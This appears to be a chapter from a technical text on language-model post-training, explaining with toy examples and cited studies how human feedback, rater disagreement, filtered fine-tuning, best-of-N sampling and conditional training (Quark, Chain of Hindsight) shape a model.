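Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback in real chats as relevant to everyone who asks the same question.

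Feedback can help models correct their answers. The researchers introduced errors into good answers and had models revise them. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback also appeared to help in real chats, but the automatic check of those fixes agreed only weakly with a human check.

A model grader may fail to detect such improvements. The researchers examined real chats where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. The grader preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who filters user-guided revisions with a grader could therefore discard many of the best ones.

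User data also raises privacy concerns. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contained sensitive personal information.

### Disagreement between groups

Taking the majority vote of more raters reduces random mistakes, but it can hide real differences in taste. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a detailed one. One randomly chosen rater picks the short answer 60% of the time, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost always does. The label looks more certain as the panel grows, even though 40% of readers still want the detailed answer. Keeping each rater's verdict and relevant background lets developers see the split.

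Raters may also differ from the model's users. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and about 85% had a university degree. The researchers argue that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect. Han and colleagues add that trained raters follow guidelines that may not reflect ordinary users' priorities.

Groups of people can judge differently even when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those with a less favourable view of AI corrected more of the system's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also changed more correct labels.

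### Raters who use AI

Some raters use a model to do their work for them. In September 2026, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for doing this. Their work involved assessing users' prompts and chatbot responses, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*.

The problem is common in research too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, most often because of their style or because workers finished unusually fast. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Many researchers warned workers not to use AI or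 disabled copying and pasting, but neither measure is reliable.

Writing style offers no clue when the judgment is just a choice between A and B. Agreement does not help either, because raters who copy the same model agree with each other. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that works as follows:

1. The developer has a model answer the same questions and groups them by its answer.
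2. Within each group, the developer measures how often two raters give the same answer to the same question.
3. The developer subtracts how often their answers match across two different questions from that group.

Suppose the model picks A on 100 questions. Two raters who copy it also pick A on all 100, so their answers match whether they are compared on the same question or on different ones, and the score is zero. Honest raters sometimes pick B and tend to pick it on the same questions, which gives a positive score. In tests on two datasets, the method worked best against raters who copied the model or answered at random on some questions. It is less reliable against raters who form an opinion and then combine it with the model's answer.

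Openly showing raters a model's suggestions also changes their judgments. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in conversations, showing some of them a model's suggestions. These people often adopted the suggestions but did not work faster. The model also scored better against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

AI can help raters check facts, as in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments, so instructions can allow it for that purpose while asking raters to reach their own verdicts.

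## Training only on the outputs people rated highly

The simplest use of a judgment is to decide whether a text enters the training set at all. Filtered fine-tuning works like this:

1. The model writes one or more outputs for each prompt.
2. People, or a reward model, rate them.
3. The developer keeps the outputs that clear a bar, such as a thumbs up or 7 out of 7, and drops the rest.
4. SFT raises the probability of the kept outputs, with the same loss that it uses for demonstrations.
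5. The new model writes a fresh batch, and the cycle starts again.

The method has several other names, including rejection sampling. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on AI agents, uses the term "reinforced fine-tuning", and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for a version in which a rule checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

### What one round does

Suppose the model from the toy example writes 1,000 summaries of the post about the boss, and one reader rates each of them. On average the counts look like this:

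| Summary | Written | Approved | Share of the approved set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 500 | 50 | 18% |
| B (wrong week) | 300 | 90 | 33% |
| C (no question) | 150 | 90 | 33% |
| D (complete) | 50 | 45 | 16% |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 100% |

A model that fits the 275 approved summaries perfectly will write the four summaries in the proportions of the last column. In general, if *a*(*y*) is the chance that a reader approves text *y*, and *ā* is the average of *a* over everything the model writes, the new distribution is

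$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(y)}{\bar a}$$

That is the old probability times the chance of approval, divided by *ā* so that everything sums to one. To find the new approval rate, multiply each new probability by *a*(*y*) once more and add up:

$$\bar a_{\text{new}} = \sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x)\,a(y)^2}{\bar a} = \bar a + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a}$$

The last step holds because the average of a square equals the variance plus the square of the average. In the example, the variance is 0.0509 and the mean is 0.275, so the approval rate rises by 0.185, from 27.5% to 46%. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.29.

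Because of the variance term, filtering raises the approval rate most when readers like some of a model's outputs much more than others. If they like all the outputs about equally, filtering leaves the approval rate about the same, whether it was high or low.

Summary B gains probability, from 30% to 33%, even though it gives the wrong week. A text gains probability whenever its chance of approval is above the current average, and B's 30% chance of approval is just above the average of 27.5%. When most of a model's outputs are poor, training can therefore reinforce mediocre ones that contain errors.

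A stricter standard helps with this but leaves fewer summaries to train on. Suppose readers now approve A 1% of the time, B 5%, C 30% and D 80%. Only 105 of the 1,000 summaries remain, but D makes up 38% of them and B's share falls to 14%.

### Several rounds

With fresh samples and fresh judgments each time, and the original readers, the toy model develops as follows:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Approval rate | KL divergence from the original |
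|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 27.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 33% | 33% | 16% | 46% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 4% | 21% | 43% | 32% | 61% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 42% | 47% | 71% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% | 89% | 2.74 |

B starts to become less common in the second round, once the average has passed it. Readers also have fewer texts to judge each round. To keep 1,000 texts, they must judge about 3,600 in the first round, 2,200 in the second and 1,600 in the third.

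After *t* rounds, a text's probability is proportional to *p*(*y*) × *a*(*y*)ᵗ, which has the same form as the solution to the RLHF problem. The model that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each text a probability proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where *r* is the reward. The two formulas are identical when the reward is the logarithm of the approval chance, *a*(*y*), and β = 1/*t*. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching result for people who pick a favourite from a set of candidates, as users of image generators do. As the number of candidates grows, the result of *t* rounds of picking and retraining approaches that of RLHF with β = 1/*t*.

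The number of rounds therefore limits drift as the KL penalty would. Two rounds correspond to a β of 0.5 and ten to a β of 0.1. *Agent Q* likewise observes that, in practice, the method limits drift only by limiting the rounds. The number of candidates also limits drift, since one round of picking from *K* candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most *K*.

All of this assumes unlimited samples and a model that fits them exactly. A real model generalises from the approved texts to similar ones. This can help, for example when it learns to include the question in other summaries, but it can also make the model overuse an opening phrase that many approved summaries share.

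Developers can also mix some reference data into every round. If half of each training set in the toy example consists of the original model's unfiltered outputs, the approval rate levels off at about 49%, with A still at 28%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture still achieves a higher average reward than the reference data and stays within a bounded KL divergence of it. Whether to accept the 49% approval rate depends on how much the developer values what the original model could do. A developer probably wouldn't care about preserving its ability to write vague summaries, but might care quite a lot about preserving the poems it could write.

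### A lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective

The match with RLHF holds when the developer draws new samples every round. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) address what SFT achieves on a single batch, using an argument they trace to older work on robot control.

Reinforcement learning wants a high approval rate for the trained model, that is, a high value of

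$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,a(y)$$

But the developer only has samples from the reference model that wrote the batch. One can still write the goal as an average over those samples, if each counts in proportion to how much more likely it has become. Call that ratio *u* = *p*_θ(*y*|*x*)/*p*_ref(*y*|*x*). (The trick requires that the trained model never writes a text the reference model could not have written.)

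For any positive number, *u* ≥ 1 + ln *u*, with equality only at *u* = 1. Replacing *u* by the smaller quantity gives

$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,a(y)\left(1 + \ln\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average log probability of the approved texts. SFT on the filtered set maximises this average, so it raises a lower bound on the approval rate.

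The trouble is that the floor drops away from the true value as the model moves. Here are four versions of the toy model, each measured against the approved summaries from the original batch:

| Model | True approval rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| After one round | 46.0% | 35.6% |
| After two rounds | 61.2% | 29.5% |
| Always writes D | 90.0% | Minus infinity |

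At the start, every ratio is 1 and the bound is exact. After one round, D is 3.27 times as likely, but the bound replaces that ratio with 1 + ln 3.27, or only 2.19. The bound peaks at the one-round model, so longer training on the same batch cannot get past 46%, and training the better two-round model on that batch would move it back toward the one-round model. A fresh batch from the new model resets all the ratios to 1, which is why the cycle is repeated.

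Qin and Springenberg illustrate this limit with a choice between two levers. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. Someone pulls them at random, and the developer keeps only the pulls that paid out. The kept set has two right pulls for every left one, so a model that imitates it pulls right two thirds of the time and gets a payout 5/6 of the time, up from 3/4 with random pulls. But the kept set contains none of the left lever's failures.

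### Giving the approved examples different weights

They propose importance-weighted SFT, which multiplies each approved example's log probability by its ratio *u*, computed from a slightly older copy of the model in training. As the model becomes more likely to pull the right lever, right pulls get more weight, and the model ends up always pulling right.

The weights make the old approved set look as though the current model had written it, so training continues as if the developer had run another round, without new samples or new judgments. But this adds no evidence. By the tenth such step in the toy example, 95% of the weight would be on the original 45 copies of D. If a reader had approved one of them by mistake, that mistake would count repeatedly. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip or smooth the weights.

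They tested the method by fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 curated examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, the model scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% after ordinary SFT on the same examples, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores were 64.1% and 60.6%. Another model had written the examples, and the researchers had no access to its probabilities, so they used the starting model's instead. The method still worked, which is encouraging, but the substitution leaves some doubt about whether the theory explains the gain.

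When raters give scores, a developer can also show the model better examples more often. Qin and Springenberg build several overlapping sets, each with a higher rating threshold than the last, and train on all of them. A text rated 7 might then appear in three sets and a text rated 5 in only one. In a simulated kitchen where a robot had to handle objects in order, plain filtering scored 45.6, the quality sets scored 58.2, and the two kinds of weighting combined scored 61.8. On data from robots that were already expert, the differences nearly vanished, as expected when the examples vary little in quality.

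Another variant weights tokens instead of using the ratings. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on an output it gives 1% probability about once in 100 samples, whereas in SFT it trains on that output every time the example comes up. Viewed as reinforcement learning, SFT therefore gives each target a reward equal to one over its probability, which is very large for unlikely targets. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) proposes to cancel this reward by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability, a method called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT).

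Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT helps in some fields and hurts in others. The likelier a text already is, the more weight it gets and the likelier it becomes, so the model drifts towards a shrinking part of its data. They added a KL penalty towards the starting model. With 10,000 training examples, average accuracy was:

| Training | Medical questions | Mathematics |
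|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| SFT | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| DFT with a KL penalty | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The penalty did not improve plain SFT, so the gain comes from the combination. Computing the penalty more than doubled memory use, from 39 to 88 gigabytes for one model, and added 24% to the training time.

These experiments tested medical and maths questions, which have right answers, and none used people's opinions of writing. A method that relies on the model's existing probabilities might do badly on style, where likely phrases are often stale.

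### OpenAI's FeedME models

The best-known use of filtered fine-tuning on human ratings went unrecognised for most of 2022. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that its InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. It named RLHF as the core technique, but added in a footnote that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method".

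OpenAI named the method "FeedME" that October in a model index for researchers. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the entries. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, using SFT on human demonstrations and on model samples that raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* described the same difference when text-davinci-003 came out.

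By then many people believed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. One of them had written a widely read forum post about the model's mode collapse, its habit of giving nearly the same answer again and again, with "due to RLHF" in the title. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the writer withdrew that explanation after hearing from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. The writer had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the error.

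The correction may not show that filtering alone can cause mode collapse, because text-davinci-002 could have copied the habits of models trained with RLHF. A commenter on the post had asked Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, which models wrote the samples. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained them, so it is still unclear whether any had been through RLHF.

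When the cutoff is as high as 7 out of 7, it makes sense to sample from trained models. At the rates Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries, getting 1,000 with a perfect score would take rating 5,000 summaries from the supervised model or about 2,200 from the RLHF model.

People still argue about whether OpenAI misled its readers. A later forum post is titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*. One commenter replied that OpenAI never explicitly lied, but that readers had to study the documentation very carefully to avoid misunderstanding it.

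FeedME shows that filtered fine-tuning was good enough for a leading company's main product, but it doesn't show much more. OpenAI announced that raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size, but that result is for the RLHF models in the accompanying paper. Comparing FeedME with text-davinci-003 doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the two may differ in data as well as method.

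### Letting a reward model choose

People can rate only a limited number of samples, but a reward model trained on a modest number of their judgments can score millions. Lambert calls training on the samples it scores highly one of the most widely used methods in preference fine-tuning and one of the least documented. There is no standard implementation, and developers can apply the method after SFT, after reinforcement learning, or both. Most reuse the prompts from their SFT stage, which is convenient but can lead to overfitting.

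Several methods from 2023 differ mainly in how they organise the cycle. RAFT samples several outputs for each prompt in a batch, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring ones and moves on to the next batch. ReST samples a large dataset and fine-tunes on it several times, raising the score threshold each time, before it samples again. This reduces the amount of generation needed. Qin and Springenberg describe the ReST family as repeatedly optimising the lower bound above, without the weights. SuperHF adds a KL penalty to the supervised loss, so the number of rounds is no longer the only limit on drift.

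In 2023, Meta used rejection sampling for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat models and added reinforcement learning only in later ones. In each round, it sampled all the outputs before fine-tuning on any of them. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 outputs per prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest for SFT, and then applied DPO.

Filtering has since become a less prominent step. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how recipes went from a single pipeline of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning in 2022 to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2025, and then to many specialist models in 2026. Developers still use filtering to make data for the intermediate supervised stages. For R1, the model that made reasoning central in 2025, DeepSeek sampled from the model after a first stage of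 reinforcement learning and kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, selected mostly for correctness. It fine-tuned on these and other data before a further stage of reinforcement learning. Human taste still plays a part in products such as Meta's character model, for which Nie and colleagues ranked candidate outputs for SFT.

Lambert suggests testing whether the reward model contributes anything by training a second model on outputs picked at random from the same samples. In theory, training a model on a random selection of its own outputs does not change it, because the selection has the same distribution as the model. In practice, the model can shift a little, so beating the untrained model is not enough to show that the reward model helped. If the model trained on highly scored outputs does not beat the one trained on random outputs, either the scores carry no information about these outputs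 or the outputs are all alike.

### Best-of-N and its imitation

A developer with a reward model can also skip the training and use best-of-N sampling, which draws *N* outputs for a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that chat products often use related techniques in their expensive tiers, where users pay for the extra computation.

Best-of-N still has a KL divergence from the original model, since it returns some texts more often than the model would. The formula is short enough to derive. Rank everything the model could write from worst to best, and let *v* be the share of the model's output that scores below a given text, so that the worst text has a *v* of 0 and the best a *v* of 1. For one random draw, all values of *v* are equally likely. For the best of *N* draws to land at *v*, one draw must fall there and the other *N* − 1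 must fall below, so the text is *N* × *v*ᴺ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the texts that best-of-N returns:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln v] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

because the average of ln *v* for the best of *N* draws is −1/*N*. The result does not depend on the task or the scores, only on *N*. It is exact when no two outputs tie, and otherwise a ceiling. In the toy example, with a judge who always ranks D above C, C above B and B above A, best-of-8 has a true divergence of 1.12, slightly below the formula's 1.20.

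| Drafts per prompt | Approval rate in the toy example | KL divergence by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 39% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 65% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 76% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 89% | 3.17 |

Each doubling of *N* doubles the compute but adds less than 0.7 to the divergence. Best-of-N can therefore optimize for reward without moving far from the original model, which makes it a common baseline for RLHF. However, the table makes it look better than it is, because no reward model ranks perfectly. As *N* grows, the selected text is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

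Generating 16 drafts for every request soon takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to run best-of-16 once on a set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning drafts. If the fit is perfect, a single draft from the fine-tuned model is as good, on average, as the best of 16 from the original. Building a set of 10,000 examples takes 160,000 drafts, as many as best-of-16 would generate for a product's first 10,000 requests. Later methods also save compute. BOND, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, trains the model to match the best-of-N distribution directly, by reducing a measure of the divergence between the two distributions.

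### One threshold or the best answer to each prompt

With many prompts, a developer has to decide whether outputs compete only with other answers to the same prompt or with everything in the batch. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four outputs each:

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
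| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The best outputs for the five prompts score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, an average of 0.76. Choosing the five best outputs overall raises the average to 0.78, but they include two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, so the developer loses a fifth of the prompts.

The skew toward easy prompts is much stronger on a realistic scale. Suppose readers approve 60% of the model's answers to easy prompts and 6% of its answers to hard ones. If the model produces equal numbers of each, applying the same threshold to both leaves ten easy examples for every hard one. The model then mostly practises what it can already do, and the imbalance grows in the next round if its hard answers don't improve.

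Reward model scores may not be comparable across prompts, because the comparisons used for training determine only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking without changing its predictions of which answer to a prompt people prefer. Using one score threshold for all prompts would then select too many cooking answers for the training set. Direct human ratings, such as 7 out of 7, are meant to follow a common standard, though raters may well be more generous with easy prompts.

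Taking the best output per prompt avoids both problems, but it keeps an output even when all the candidates are bad. A sensible compromise is to also drop any output that falls below a modest threshold, preferably a threshold that people have checked. Prompts that never produce an acceptable output are good candidates for written demonstrations.

### Lost variety

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if filtering is repeated endlessly, the model ends up writing only the highest-reward texts among those it could write at the start, and the variance of the reward falls to zero. In the toy example, the model would write only summary D. Filtering cannot add a better summary E that the model never writes.

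Texts with the same reward keep their relative shares, so in principle ten equally good poems could all remain. But people rarely like two poems exactly equally, and repetition magnifies small differences. If readers approve one poem 80% of the time and another 78%, equal shares become a ratio of 1.3 to 1 after ten rounds and nearly 13 to 1 after 100. Differences in taste between groups change the shares faster. If 60% of readers approve only short answers and 40% only detailed ones, a model that starts with equal shares writes 88% short answers after five rounds and 98% after ten.

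The experiments behind this theory used simple synthetic data and small images, and repeated selection amplified the selector's biases. They held people's preferences fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets preferences and the model influence each other, with tests on images and on news text from GPT-2. It identifies changing preferences as a further risk and proposes an algorithm to choose which reference data to mix in, and how much. The concern is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues had already noticed in 2019 that raters' standards moved as the model changed.

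Abilities that the filter does not select for can disappear too. While developing Llama 2, Meta trained one version only on samples from the previous version, and noticed that it had become worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then put the best samples from all earlier rounds back into the training set, where they worked much like the reference data in the theory.

For most tasks, then, a few rounds are better than many. A developer can also keep more than one good output per prompt, remove near-duplicates, and count how many distinct answers the model gives before and after each round.

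### The outputs that raters rejected

Filtering discards all 725 rejections among the 1,000 judgments in the toy example, and with them the evidence that readers prefer D to A, the vague summary. Readers rejected 450 of the 500 copies of A and only 5 of the 50 copies of D. The approved set holds 50 copies of A and 45 of D, so on its own it makes A look slightly more popular.

Training on rejected texts with the sign of their loss reversed lowers their probability, but this loss has no minimum because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The model can keep reducing the loss by pushing the probability of bad texts closer to zero, which may ruin the rest of its language. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes filtering as a simple way to prevent that collapse, because the SFT loss on good texts alone has a minimum that training can converge to. However, a model trained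 without negative examples stays closer to the one that wrote the samples, so the developer has to collect a fresh batch sooner.

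## Labelling outputs with their rating and asking for good ones

Conditional training makes use of the outputs that filtering throws away. The developer keeps every output and marks it with its rating:

1. The model writes outputs, and people or a reward model rate them, just as in filtering.
2. The developer adds each output's rating to its prompt, either as a word such as "Good" or "Bad" or as a score.
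3. SFT raises the probability of every output, given its prompt and label.
4. At use, every prompt carries the label "Good".

The loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the label *c* as an extra condition:

$$-\sum_{(x,y,c)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The model therefore also learns to write bad summaries on request. Nobody needs those, but learning them may help it write good ones.

### A perfect fit only matches filtering

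Here are the 1,000 summaries of the post about the boss again, now with both labels:

| Summary | "Good" label | "Bad" label | Share when asked for "Good" | Share when asked for "Bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 50 | 450 | 18% | 62% |
| B (wrong week) | 90 | 210 | 33% | 29% |
| C (no question) | 90 | 60 | 33% | 8% |
| D (complete) | 45 | 5 | 16% | 1% |
| Total | 275 | 725 | 100% | 100% |

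When asked for "Good", a model that fits this data perfectly writes the four summaries in the same proportions as the approved set, so readers approve 46% of its outputs, the same rate as after one round of filtering. They approve 20.5% of its outputs when it is asked for "Bad".

If the model had separate parameters for each label, training on the 725 bad summaries could not affect how it writes good ones. Any gain over filtering must therefore come from parameters that both labels share. Whichever label it is given, the model has to know English, the form of a summary and how to pick out events in a post, and even a vague summary is an example of most of that. A large model trained on only the 275 approved summaries might memorise them.

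There is modest theoretical support for the idea that low-rated outputs can help a model learn to produce good ones. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analysed the same technique for control tasks, where the label is a total score. They note that a sufficiently simple and structured model can use low-scoring examples to learn about high-scoring behaviour, but their bounds on how much data the technique needs are similar to those for filtering.

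### Control codes and Quark

CTRL, a language model from 2019, was trained on texts that began with control codes, so that users could steer its output with the same codes. In 2021, Decision Transformer applied the idea to control tasks by labelling records of past behaviour with their rewards and then asking for behaviour with a high reward.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined such labels with fresh samples. It sorts the model's outputs by reward into equal-sized groups, five in the main experiments, and gives each group its own label. It then trains the model on all the groups, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, and generates the next batch of samples conditioned on the best label.

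The main task was to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic text, using Google's toxicity classifier as the reward. Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0% to 3.5%. PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, reduced it to 4.4%. Human raters judged each method's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons and called the rest ties, but they found Quark's text more fluent in 28% of comparisons and PPO's in 18%.

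Lu and colleagues also varied which samples the model trained on. Perplexity here measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Version | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, fresh samples under the best label | 3.5% | 12.7 |
| Best group only, with its label | 1.4% | 21.9 |
| Best group only, no labels | 14.6% | 14.2 |
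| All groups, samples from the original model only | 18.3% | 12.5 |

Training on the best group alone, with its label, lowered toxicity further but made the text less fluent and more repetitive. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to the best samples, which fits the idea that bad examples help by teaching ordinary language. Of the two versions trained on only the best group, one was ten times as likely as the other to write something toxic. This is hard to explain, because a label that never changes carries no information, so the two should behave alike. The last row shows how much Quark depends on fresh samples.

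### Labels from the start of pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used labels throughout pretraining. They automatically scored every sentence, or every line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents. The model's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining.

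The researchers compared conditional training with filtering on toxicity, leaks of personal information and Python code style. Filtering was competitive and did best on code style, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from a much stronger reference model, which they took as a sign of lost ability. Conditional training mostly preserved ability on language tasks, but filtering did as well or better on a test of writing working code.

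Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels later. On personal information, the final score was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels appeared only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they appeared only in the last tenth. These models had 124 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to current models, which are much larger.

A model trained on text with labels inside it learns to write the labels too, so it could generate the "bad" token and then a bad sentence. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes preventing this by setting the probability of the "bad" token to zero during generation. For ordinary prose, the researchers also blocked the "good" token.

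### Scores in the prompt

The NVIDIA paper *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* compares conditional training with filtering on a chat model with 8 billion parameters. A reward model scored about 100,000 answers, and the score went into the prompt as a number. GPT-4 then graded the trained models' answers to 160 questions:

| Training | Average grade out of 10 | GPU hours |
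|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| SFT weighted by reward | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Human reviewers also rated conditional training as highly as PPO and higher than filtering. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness but not truth, so longer answers may explain part of the result. When a user asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, the reward-weighted model answered only "Technological progress", the filtered model wrote two sentences, and the conditional model wrote a paragraph. The filter was also lenient, keeping every answer that scored above average.

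A developer can put several scores in the prompt, one for each quality. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training toolkit, supports this and gives the SteerLM method as an example.

### Chain of Hindsight

*Languages are Rewards* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) describes Chain of Hindsight, which puts a good and a bad answer to the same prompt into one training sequence. A sequence might contain a Reddit post, then "a bad summary is:" followed by the summary that raters rejected, then "a good summary is:" followed by the one they preferred. The model therefore learns to write the preferred summary with the rejected one in its context, which doesn't happen when each sequence contains a single labelled answer.

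The phrases come from a fixed list of templates, so they are not criticisms of particular outputs. Some templates put the good output first, which means the model also learns to write one without a bad draft to look at. At use, the prompt contains only the positive phrase. (Three templates in the published list have their labels the wrong way round, probably by mistake.)

The loss counts only the tokens of the outputs, not the phrases that label them. Because two summaries of a post share many words, the model could lower its loss by copying from the earlier one. The researchers therefore hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training, down from 15% in the first version of the paper. They also mixed in pretraining text to limit overfitting.

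If both outputs come from the same model and raters always pick the better one, a perfectly fitted model asked for a good output matches best-of-2 sampling. In the toy example, its approval rate is 39%, below the 46% from filtering. As with single labels, any further gain must come from the shared parameters.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT on three public sets of human preferences, covering summaries, dialogue and answers to questions. They hired 75 raters to compare outputs. The table gives the share of comparisons won by each side, averaged over the rating criteria, with ties making up the rest:

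| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred outputs | 44.0% to 28.2% | 39.4% to 19.1% |
| A single label per output | 42.3% to 29.6% | 36.8% to 22.1% |
| RLHF with PPO | 45.3% to 30.8% | 36.9% to 23.4% |

For dialogue, the researchers replaced the assistant's replies in existing conversations, because live chats would have cost too much. The human in each conversation was therefore responding to replies that the raters did not see.

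Chain of Hindsight's win over RLHF is the most striking result but also the least reliable, because the researchers trained the RLHF model themselves. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat that model by 14.5 points, close to its 15.8-point lead over plain SFT. Margins between models can't always be compared this way, but this suggests that their RLHF model was barely better than SFT. Stiennon and colleagues had found a large gap between RLHF and SFT on the same kind of Reddit posts. The result therefore shows that Chain of Hindsight can beat one implementation of PPO, which is notoriously hard to tune, but not that it beats RLHF done well.

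The comparisons with SFT and single labels are more convincing, since these methods are simple to run and used the same preference data. On summaries, Chain of Hindsight beat single labels by 12.7 points and SFT by only about three points more, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the two outputs together.

Varied wording added little. When raters compared the full method with a version that used only plain good and bad labels, 74.3% of the results were ties, and the full method won 15.1% to 10.6%. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.)

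Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on small models and outperformed it only as model size increased. A small model may not have the capacity to learn both good and bad outputs. The method also makes training sequences longer, which increases the compute needed for training.

### When the label fails

If a model ignores the label, it writes good and bad outputs in their original proportions. In the toy example, the approval rate would stay at 27.5%. Filtering avoids this failure because it removes the bad outputs from the training data.

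Using a label lowers the training loss only slightly. In the toy example, knowing the label lowers the average loss from 1.142 to about 1.017. A label with two values can lower the total loss on a text by at most ln 2, or 0.69, on average, however long the text is. A summary of 40 tokens with an average loss of 2 per token has a total loss of 80, so the label accounts for less than 1% of it. This may be why labelling every sentence worked better for Korbak and colleagues.

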